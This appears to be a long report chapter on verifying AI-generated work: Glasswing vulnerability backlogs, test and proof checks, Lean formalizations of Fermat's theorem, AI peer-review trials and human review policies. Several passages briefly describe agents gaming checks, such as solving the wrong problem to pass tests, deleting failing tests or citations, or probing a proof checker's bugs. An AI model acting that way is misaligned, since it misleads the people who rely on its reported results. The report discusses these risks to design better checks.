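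Anthropic keeps a public record of a much larger backlog. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, the company and its partners use Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. For the open-source part of this work, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
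| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a harsher assessment based on the ledger in which Anthropic tracks individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 1,654 duplicates, and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between September 8 and November 2, the number of candidates grew by 11,813 and the number marked fixed by only 15.

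According to *Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) puts the broader total at 421 in September, so it rose by 208 over the two months, not 15. VulnCheck exaggerates the standstill, but even by the broader count, Claude models found 57 new candidates for every new patch.

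Anthropic says that human checking limits the pace, and that patches lag because they take a long time to make. In October it began offering projects a way to get findings without waiting for that checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduces OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers unreviewed findings to check themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) page acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed by reports, and says the service is for those that can keep up with the serious ones.

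curl enrolled. On November 5 it received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs, as Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and one as medium. VulnCheck reports that, of the first 34 that curl published, the maintainers decided 19 weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had nine left to assess.

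Anthropic's own test of an early version went much better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers examined 97 findings and judged only one invalid. Eleven were real but already known, and 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting. The two results are compatible because the testers examined only findings rated high or critical, and a finding that curl rejects as a vulnerability can still be a real bug.

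### Ronacher's criticism of unattended loops

The programmer Armin Ronacher maintains open-source software and uses agents himself. In *Agent Psychosis* (2026), he complains about pull requests that take a minute to generate and an hour to review. He also criticizes what he calls slop loops, in which people run many agents with almost no quality control. His example is Beads, a task tracker for agents that had reached 240,000 lines of code.

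His later essay *The Coming Loop* (2026) explains why he thinks loops make code worse. A model that encounters a failure tends to add a local defense against it instead of removing the cause. If some of the shop's orders lacked a currency, an agent might make each page assume dollars. It would be better to reject any order without a currency. Each defense makes the program look sturdier but also makes it harder to understand, and an unattended loop keeps adding them.

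Ronacher finds that loops work very well for tasks such as translating a program into another language, testing ways to make it faster, and scanning for security flaws. The result there is either a mechanical translation that someone can verify or something that doesn't have to last. He objects to using loops for code that people will have to maintain.

Ronacher quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that he no longer prompts Claude himself and that his job is to write the loops that do. People who run such loops judge the code by a different standard. Lopopolo accepts that agents' code won't always suit human taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to the agents that will work on it later.

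Ronacher and Lopopolo disagree mainly about whether people need to understand the code. Ronacher wants to be able to explain a system without first asking an agent. He worries that a team could lose access to the best models, through higher prices or trade restrictions, and be unable to maintain its own product. Lopopolo's standard does nothing to reduce that risk. But duplication matters by his standard too if longer programs cost more for agents to extend, as the correlations in SlopCodeBench suggest.

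Ronacher also saw little sign in June that models were improving in this respect, and thought they might be getting worse. The later SlopCodeBench results contradict him on verbosity and are mixed on erosion. They don't directly measure excessive defensiveness, which is his main complaint. He doesn't expect to avoid loops himself. He thinks that if attackers and researchers continuously run agents against a project, its maintainers will need agents at least to sort and reproduce the reports.

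### Ways to limit the excess

Size limits, such as the one OpenAI's team puts on files, catch some kinds of growth. A complexity limit of 10 per function would have flagged the first version of Claude's main function, which scored 13, long before it reached 92. But the shop's price functions would pass any such limit because each is only two lines long. A duplicate detector could find the copied ones, though it might miss one that an agent had written differently.

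**Credit for deletion** would correct an incentive to add code. At the company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer, a change that removed six duplicates would count the same as one that added a seventh. Rewarding deleted lines directly is risky, since an agent could earn the reward by deleting tests or necessary checks. GPT-5.5 solved fewer checkpoints when told to write leaner code, which suggests that even mild pressure to write less can hurt performance. OpenAI's approach seems safer because it makes clean-up a separate task with its own pull requests.

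Evidence makes each finding quicker to check. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL told Help Net Security that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it immediately. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that confirms each finding and attaches proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects, compared with about 12% of those Anthropic has reported. Many of Anthropic's reports are recent, so the gap may narrow.

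The evidence also has to support the claim being made. Anthropic's reports to curl came with code that reproduced each problem, but the maintainers rejected more than half of those they published. Reproducing a crash proves a bug exists, but to prove a vulnerability, the report must also show that an attacker could cause the crash and benefit from it, which depends on how people use the software. Stenberg considers AI very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they are vulnerabilities. A strict demand for proof will also exclude some real faults that are hard to demonstrate, such as those that depend on timing.

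Caps on submissions protect people's time most directly. curl now lets each contributor have only two pull requests open at once, whether or not they use AI, so that they finish one properly before sending more. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports as early as May, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities in a month*. Projects that use OSS Scanner can pause it.

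A cap on findings works only if the reviewer sends the most important ones first. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, so its ratings are a poor way to choose which to send first. The flaws the reviewer holds back stay in the software, where an attacker may find them. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. A team that caps its own AI reviewer can avoid some of this by listing the remaining findings for its clean-up agents, as long as security flaws don't count toward the cap.

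## Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

When Codex reviewed Claude's contest programs, it broke 13 that had worked and repaired three. The new versions replaced the old ones without being run first. An outside check is a test, compiler, proof checker or other procedure whose result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. A team can run one at the end of each round and accept a new version only if it passes everything the old version passed. A check that stopped ten of the 13 broken programs would have left three broken and three repaired, with no net harm from the review.

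If the check catches all damage, the damage rate β falls to zero. The share of drafts that are correct after *n* rounds is then

*p*ₙ = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − α)ⁿ

Suppose 70% of drafts are correct at the start and each round repairs half of the rest. The share of correct drafts rises to 85%, then 92.5%, then 96%. If each round also broke 5% of the correct drafts and there were no check, the share would never get past 91%. Real loops improve more slowly because the easy faults get fixed first and the rule also rejects any repair that has to go through a broken intermediate version.

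"Correct" here means only that the work passes the check, and a loop that keeps trying until something passes will also accept work that passes by mistake. Suppose each attempt at an easy task has a 30% chance of being right and a 2% chance of being wrong in a way the tests miss. Then 2 in 32 passing programs, or about 6%, are wrong. On a hard task, where the chance of being right is also 2%, half of the passing programs are wrong, even though the tests are equally good. The writer must also be unable to change the check, since it could otherwise pass by deleting the tests it fails.

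### What each kind of check guarantees

Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order. The table starts with the weakest check.

| Check | What a pass shows | A faulty function that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | Whatever the input, any result will be a list of numbers | One that always returns an empty list |
| Tests | The function gives the right answer on the lists somebody chose | One that drops repeated numbers, if no test list has any |
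| Comparison with a trusted program | The two programs agree on every list tried | One that fails on lists longer than any tried, or shares a fault with the trusted program |
| Formal proof | The function meets its written specification on every possible list | One that always returns an empty list, if the specification demands only ascending order |

Type checks take seconds and cover every input, but they establish much less about each one than tests do about the far fewer inputs they cover. Comparing a new program's output with that of an existing program that does the same job saves people from working out the expected answers, so a machine can try a million inputs overnight. Developers who are translating old software into another language already have a program to compare against, but developers of a new product usually don't.

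A formal proof covers every case, but only if someone has written down exactly what the program should do. It would have exposed the fault in the earlier invoice page only if the specification said that customers may not see one another's invoices, and a team that forgot to test for this might well forget to specify it.

### A compiler checked against another compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. No agent was in charge. Each claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, and tests determined whether its work was good enough.

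Carlini put most of his effort into those tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because agents will solve the wrong problem if doing so passes the check. Running every test took too long, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could see what it had just broken. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

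This worked until the compiler passed 99% of its test suites and the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel either starts or doesn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then added a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled by the agents' compiler were fine. If it didn't, the test moved more of those files to GCC until it had isolated the fault. Halving the set of suspect files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. Agents could now work on different bugs at once. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files both went through the new compiler, and finding those pairs required another technique.

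The finished compiler can build Linux for three processor families. Toward the end, though, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks on every change and stricter enforcement, but he still lists frequent breakage among the limits he couldn't overcome. He doesn't report how often the checks stopped a bad change or how often they missed one.

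The compiler also has weaknesses that its main tests weren't designed to catch. The code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of startup code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that piece instead, and a test that checks only whether Linux starts will still pass.

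### How Lean accepts a step

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs, and a small part of it called the kernel checks every step. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026) gives the example of proving that the square of an odd number is odd. A number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. To prove the claim, the writer has to supply a whole number *m* for which *n*² = 2*m* + 1. Squaring 2*k* + 1 gives 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, so *m* = 2*k*² + 2*k* works.

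Lean has to derive the equality of the two sides from definitions and theorems it has already accepted, and the kernel checks that each step follows. If the writer offers *m* = 2*k*² + *k* instead, the two sides are 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 and 4*k*² + 2*k* + 1, and the proof fails. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a guess.

Lean has two loopholes. A writer can fill a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, or assume a claim as an axiom instead of proving it. A finished proof should contain no `sorry` and use only axioms that mathematicians accept, such as Lean's three standard ones.

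### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. He spent a year closing it, partly with Richard Taylor. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first version of the proof in which a computer had checked every step. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it over 11 days in August, in about 13 million lines of Lean.

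Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes this platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. To prove statement A, an agent can write a proof that assumes two simpler statements, B and C. Lean checks that A follows from B and C, which other agents then prove or split again. Anyone working on A needs to read B's statement but not its proof.

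Agents also reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. Lean would have rejected any proof of a false statement, so none could have entered the finished proof, but agents could have wasted days on one and on whatever depended on it. On the last morning, a reviewer passed a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove others). According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, a reviewer admitted to passing another false lemma. These mistakes could only waste time, whereas in most of the systems described so far, a fault that a reviewer misses ends up in the product.

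Late on August 17, Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, but the agents warned that this wasn't yet a full check. The platform had compiled each proof separately, so it could have missed circular proofs, in which A relies on B and B relies on A. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems elsewhere and then built them as a single project, set to fail if it found a `sorry` (a placeholder for a missing proof) or any axiom beyond the three allowed. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matched a short reference file. The whole proof was also accepted by nanoda, a version of the kernel written by other people in a different programming language.

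Nobody had to read the 13 million lines, which would have taken one of Fagan's inspection teams more than 80 years at 600 lines a day.

In November, a team of 1,000 agents formalized the theorem again in 28.7 hours. Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues report that this proof is one-seventh as long as the first and took a third as many output tokens. The agents had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer them, but Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself, along with the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The speed therefore doesn't show how long 1,000 agents would take to formalize a theorem from the published mathematics alone.

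*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how one agent led 999 helpers. The lead first split the statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents, which had proved three after 27 minutes. It then postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and put nearly everyone on the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, and one agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. About 750 helpers broke it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it less than half an hour before the run ended.

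This division of labor worked better for the proof than for the compiler because the two were checked differently. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, proving another can't make it false, so 1,000 agents can add theorems without damaging one another's. A compiler's features share code, so a change that helps one may break another in a case no test covers. The September proof has a similar weakness only when its foundations change. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean and its mathematical library, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair.

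Lean doesn't check whether a proof is well written, either. About two in five theorem statements in the September proof's files are word-for-word copies of one in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Several famous theorems appear only in the restricted form that this proof needed. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Wiles had already proved the theorem, so the new result is about how much a computer can now check.

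### What a checked proof leaves to people

Someone still has to make sure that Lean checked the right claim. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that covers too few numbers is more dangerous. If it covered only whole numbers strictly between 0 and 1, of which there are none, Lean would accept a one-line proof of a worthless theorem.

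The statement of Fermat's theorem is about as easy to check as any, because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other theorems depend on long chains of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks in the theory of symmetry. According to Xena, a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the theorem says, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false. The proof is good evidence against careless mistakes, but weaker evidence against a definition that makes the theorem too easy to prove.

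The Lean statement also has to match what the accompanying paper claims. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September came with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper is therefore studying an argument that Lean didn't check.

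The dispute over OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is about the announcement. The company said it had proved that the theory exists, which is part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the released Lean code proves a weak kind of existence that the problem's official description explicitly excludes. If he is right, the announcement can be misleading even if every step of the proof is valid.

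People also have to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked because of a bug in every stable version up to that one. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions another bug, from summer 2026, that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. Such bugs matter more when agents write the proofs, since an agent that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted might stumble on one.

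Running a proof through a second kernel helps because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues, a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Independently written programs can still share faults, but a false theorem would get through only if both kernels accepted the same invalid step, which is far less likely than a bug in either. This matters because some proofs now have no other check. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on November 20, runs to about 17 million lines. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day.

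Even running the checker can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, but his computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until he had compiled it himself.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. None of the three had Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI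 revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and a representative said that it had released about half of the results without full verification. OpenAI withdrew three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, which is less than 1%, but that figure includes only the problems it had noticed by the next day. Lean would have caught a sign error like this one, which spread because two other manuscripts built on the manuscript that contained it.

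Lean code that accompanies a manuscript doesn't necessarily verify its main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw it listed next to the paper could easily assume it did.

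The release also shows how quickly such work becomes too much for people to read. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro. The list of abstracts alone fills about 40 pages, which one mathematician called overwhelming. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had been formally verified.

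Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The company would have received somewhat less publicity, but other people would have had much less to read. It is also becoming reasonable to ask this of authors in general. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians can now verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. Researchers at Anthropic used three personal subscriptions to formalize, in three days, a well-known theorem about sums of three primes.

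Verification in Lean wouldn't have settled every complaint, because it doesn't check whether an argument is original. In Scientific American, the mathematician Stephen Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing him. He says a proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his but presents that argument as new.

### Trials of AI in peer review

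Most papers aren't proofs, and their referees usually have nothing to run. Several large trials have tested what AI can do for them.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that gave reviewers private feedback at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The system looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks in their reviews, and suggested improvements. Other models screened each suggestion before the reviewers saw it, and reviewers were free to ignore the suggestions. The researchers chose more than 20,000 reviews at random to receive this feedback and compared them with reviews that got none.

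About a quarter (27%) of the reviewers who received feedback changed their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. The changed reviews grew by an average of 80 words, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them more informative. Discussions between authors and reviewers were also longer in the group chosen for feedback, and the feedback probably caused this difference because the group was chosen at random. The comparison of changed reviews is weaker evidence because it covers only reviewers who chose to make changes. Neither result shows that the conference accepted better papers.

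AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had AI review the papers themselves. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), every main-track paper that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review, and the system produced all 22,977 in less than a day. The AI reviews supplemented the human ones and gave no scores. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions about the research.

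The speed is impressive, but a survey can't establish accuracy because an author may prefer a detailed, polite review that misses the paper's main flaw. Every paper also received an AI review, so there was no comparison group without one.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring accuracy. It used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas, calculations, figures and tables, but not matters of judgment such as novelty. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. That figure is the checker's precision, and doesn't show how many mistakes it missed. Most of the mistakes were fairly minor. At NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, the checker found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. All of these papers had already passed human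 review, so an AI check before publication would have been useful.

The checker did well on questions that a reader can settle by redoing a calculation. The ICLR and AAAI trials dealt mostly with questions that could not be settled that way, so their evaluations relied on people's opinions of the reviews.

### Which parts of a document can have outside checks

Even a report with nothing to run contains claims that a program can check.

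| Part of the document | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The cited work exists, its details match, and the quoted words appear in it | Whether it supports the claim, and whether someone else deserved the credit |
| Calculations | The result follows from the numbers given | Whether it was the right calculation to do |
| Data analysis | The published code and data produce the reported figures | Whether the data are genuine and measure the right thing |
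| Proofs | The formal proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the paper claims the same thing |
| Conclusions | Whether figures in the summary match those in the body | Whether the evidence justifies them, and whether they matter |

Some of these checks need no data. Suppose a paper reports that 25 people each gave a whole-number rating and that the average was 3.47. The total must be a whole number, so the average has to be a multiple of 0.04. It could be 3.44 or 3.48, but 3.47 is impossible. Brown and Heathers published this method in 2016 as the GRIM test, and a program can apply it to thousands of papers. The test can't show whether an impossible average is a typing error, a miscount or an invention.

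Models can help prepare checks like these without deciding the result. An agent can find every average in a paper and the number of people it covers, and a few lines of code can do the division. If the agent copies a number wrongly, anyone can spot the error by looking at the page. For citations, an agent can find the passage that supposedly supports a claim, and a program can confirm that the passage exists. A person or another model then has to judge a paragraph instead of a whole paper.

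In a review loop for documents, a team could reject any revision that breaks a citation or a sum. It would also need to compare each revision with the previous version, since an agent can get rid of a failing citation by deleting the claim it was meant to support.

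## What people still read, decide and answer for

A team with good tests and AI reviewers still has to decide which changes a person will read. The team that builds Anthropic's Claude Code made that decision a few files at a time. Two members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, explained how in a July 2026 interview, which Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

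### How the Claude Code team handed over review

At first, people reviewed every change. Then the team looked for files where the AI reviewer caught every issue, and stopped requiring a person to read changes to those files. When a change caused an incident, the team worked out how the AI reviewer could have caught it and added the change to a set of tests that later versions of the reviewer have to pass. The team also runs its tests on each new model before switching to it. The handover took more than six months.

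People still read changes to the core of the product. Each critical area has a code owner, a person who is responsible for its quality and must approve every change. One such area is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The AI reviewer examines every pull request and often does most of the reviewing. If a change is complicated, its author may prepare an explanation to help people review it.

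Wu said the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues" in the files that people stopped reading, but that figure leaves out any fault that both the AI reviewer and people missed and that never caused trouble. Once people stop reading a file's changes, they learn of a missed fault mainly when something breaks. Some faults never break anything, such as the online shop's seven copies of one calculation.

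The figure also means little without the number of issues, which Wu didn't give. A reviewer that catches 80% of faults will catch all five faults in a folder about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If a team tested it on 30 folders with five known faults each, it would get a perfect record on about ten of them by luck. A perfect record on 30 faults in one folder would be much better evidence, because the same reviewer would achieve it only about once in 800 tries.

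Tests based on past incidents mostly protect against faults like those that have already happened. The interview shows that a team can run a major product this way, but not how many faults get through. The team could estimate that by having people read a random sample of the changes that agents now review alone.

### Choosing what people read

The Claude Code team chose mainly by possible damage, which is often clear before anyone opens a change. Gill, the CodeRabbit chief executive, told Kerner that he would sort changes by how they could fail and how much they could affect, "regardless of who wrote the code". The consultancy Scott Logic advises engineers, product owners and security teams to agree in advance where a fault would be mildly annoying and where it would be catastrophic. Many teams apparently don't do this. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), which presents a review process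 designed with practitioners, describes review effort as spread without regard to risk. In LeadDev's survey, only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could reach.

A team can also have a person read any change that its AI reviewers disagree about. Monperrus similarly wants people to step in when agents are uncertain. If one reviewer reports a serious fault and another reports that there is none, at least one of them is wrong, so the change is probably worth a person's time. Agreement is much weaker evidence and a poor reason to take a change off the reading list, because models share many of their mistakes.

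Novelty matters because an AI reviewer's record comes from past changes and is weak evidence of how well the reviewer will judge a change unlike any of them. Novelty is hard to define, so a policy needs signs that a program can detect, such as a library or outside service that the product hasn't used before.

CodeRabbit also tracks the defects that each engineer introduces. If someone ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reads all of that engineer's changes until their record improves. An agent's record is less useful because a new model or new instructions can make it out of date overnight. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. When judging AI-written changes, respondents gave less weight to the author's track record than for human-written ones, and more to the size of the change and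 the expertise of whoever had prompted the agent.

### Ten changes under one policy

Suppose the online shop adopts this policy, in which the first rule that fits a change applies:

1. The owner of the area reads any change to payments, customers' data, the structure of the database, or the tests and instructions that control the AI reviewers.
2. An engineer reads any change if two AI reviewers disagree about whether it has a blocking fault.
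3. An engineer reads any change that adds an outside service or library.
4. An engineer reads the first 50 changes from any new model.
5. Agents approve everything else if the tests pass, and people read one in 20 of these changes at random.

| Change | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the help page | 5 | Agents |
| Let customers download old invoices | 1 | Owner of customer accounts |
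| Add a column to the table of orders | 1 | Owner of the database |
| Change the color of a button | 5 | Agents |
| Delete a test that sometimes fails | 1 | Owner of the tests |
| Speed up product search (one AI reviewer reports missing results, the other finds nothing) | 2 | An engineer |
| Send delivery updates through a new text-message service | 3 | An engineer |
| Rename a function in 40 files | 5 | Agents |
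| Reword an email, using a model adopted last week | 4 | An engineer |
| Round the prices shown on product pages | 5 | Agents |

The function rename affects the most files, but agents can approve it because the tests will probably fail if any use of the old name was missed. The change to the invoice page goes to an owner, even if it is short. Under Cloudflare's rules, a small version of that change could have skipped the security reviewer.

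The policy fails to catch a problem with the last change. Suppose the checkout charges the price shown on the product page, and nobody remembered this when writing the policy. Customers now pay the rounded price. Rule 1 didn't apply because the agent edited a display function, and the tests passed because they check each page separately. After the incident, the team can add that function to rule 1 and use the change to test its AI reviewers, as the Claude Code team does.

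People read six of these ten changes. That would be far too many for a busy team, but the example includes more risky changes than an ordinary day. Rule 4 is the easiest to relax. The team could apply it only to changes that affect how the program behaves, since an engineer gains little from reading a reworded email.

### Who answers for a change that nobody read

LeadDev asked who is accountable for how code behaves in production if one AI agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. The second figure may be low partly because a change in this scenario might have no human approver.

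CloudBees' *When AI-generated code breaks production, can you trace who approved it?* (2026) reports a different answer from its survey of leaders at large companies, 46% of whom said that responsibility falls to the chief technology officer or the vice president of engineering. CloudBees sells software delivery tools, and CodeRabbit sponsored LeadDev's survey, so neither source is neutral. The answers are compatible, though, because a company might expect the requester to get a fault repaired and the chief technology officer to explain it to customers.

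Holding the requester accountable works badly when requests are informal or long-standing. Claude Tag, the assistant in the documentation example, now writes 65% of the pull requests that Anthropic's product engineers merge. A user can tell it once to watch a channel for bug reports and open a pull request for each, and it will keep doing so as long as the channel exists. A year later, that user may have changed jobs. Requesters who aren't programmers can explain why they wanted a change, but usually can't tell whether it is safe.

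Naming an owner in advance for each part of the product is a better choice, because the owner knows the code and is responsible for it before anything goes wrong. But the owner also needs the power to stop agents and decide what they may merge, or they will only be taking the blame for problems they couldn't prevent.

Reviewers increasingly ask for such an owner. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, quotes one respondent as saying, "I now ask who will own the change after merge." For AI-written changes, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review, compared with 14.6% for changes written by a person. The paper also cites a study by Hora and Robbes, which found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement. GitHub describes the pull request as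 a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it".

These are project rules and company positions, not laws. Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability", but doesn't say there which laws require it. PCI DSS, the industry security standard for businesses that handle card payments, has required companies to review custom software before release since at least version 4.0, published in 2022. The standard allows automated review. If people do the review, they can't have written the code, and management has to approve the change. A legal duty to answer for software doesn't necessarily require anyone to read every change, so a regulated company has to check what its own rules require.

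### What a person's approval is worth

An approval can mean that someone checked a change, or only that they accept responsibility for it. If the approver couldn't follow the change, the approval can only mean that they accept responsibility. In LeadDev's survey, 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 11% said reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

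Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of them wrong. Labeling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. So people may approve a change because they don't understand it well enough to find anything wrong with it.

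Habit might make this worse. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

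Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because people who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting their code as closely as before. That argument is weak, since someone with good reason to trust an author can sensibly read less, and better code leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents' code had improved, but the study didn't measure whether it had.

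Counts of how often people review agents' work at all are more reassuring but harder to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the one who had started the agent. Independent review looks more or less common than for human-written work depending on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author.

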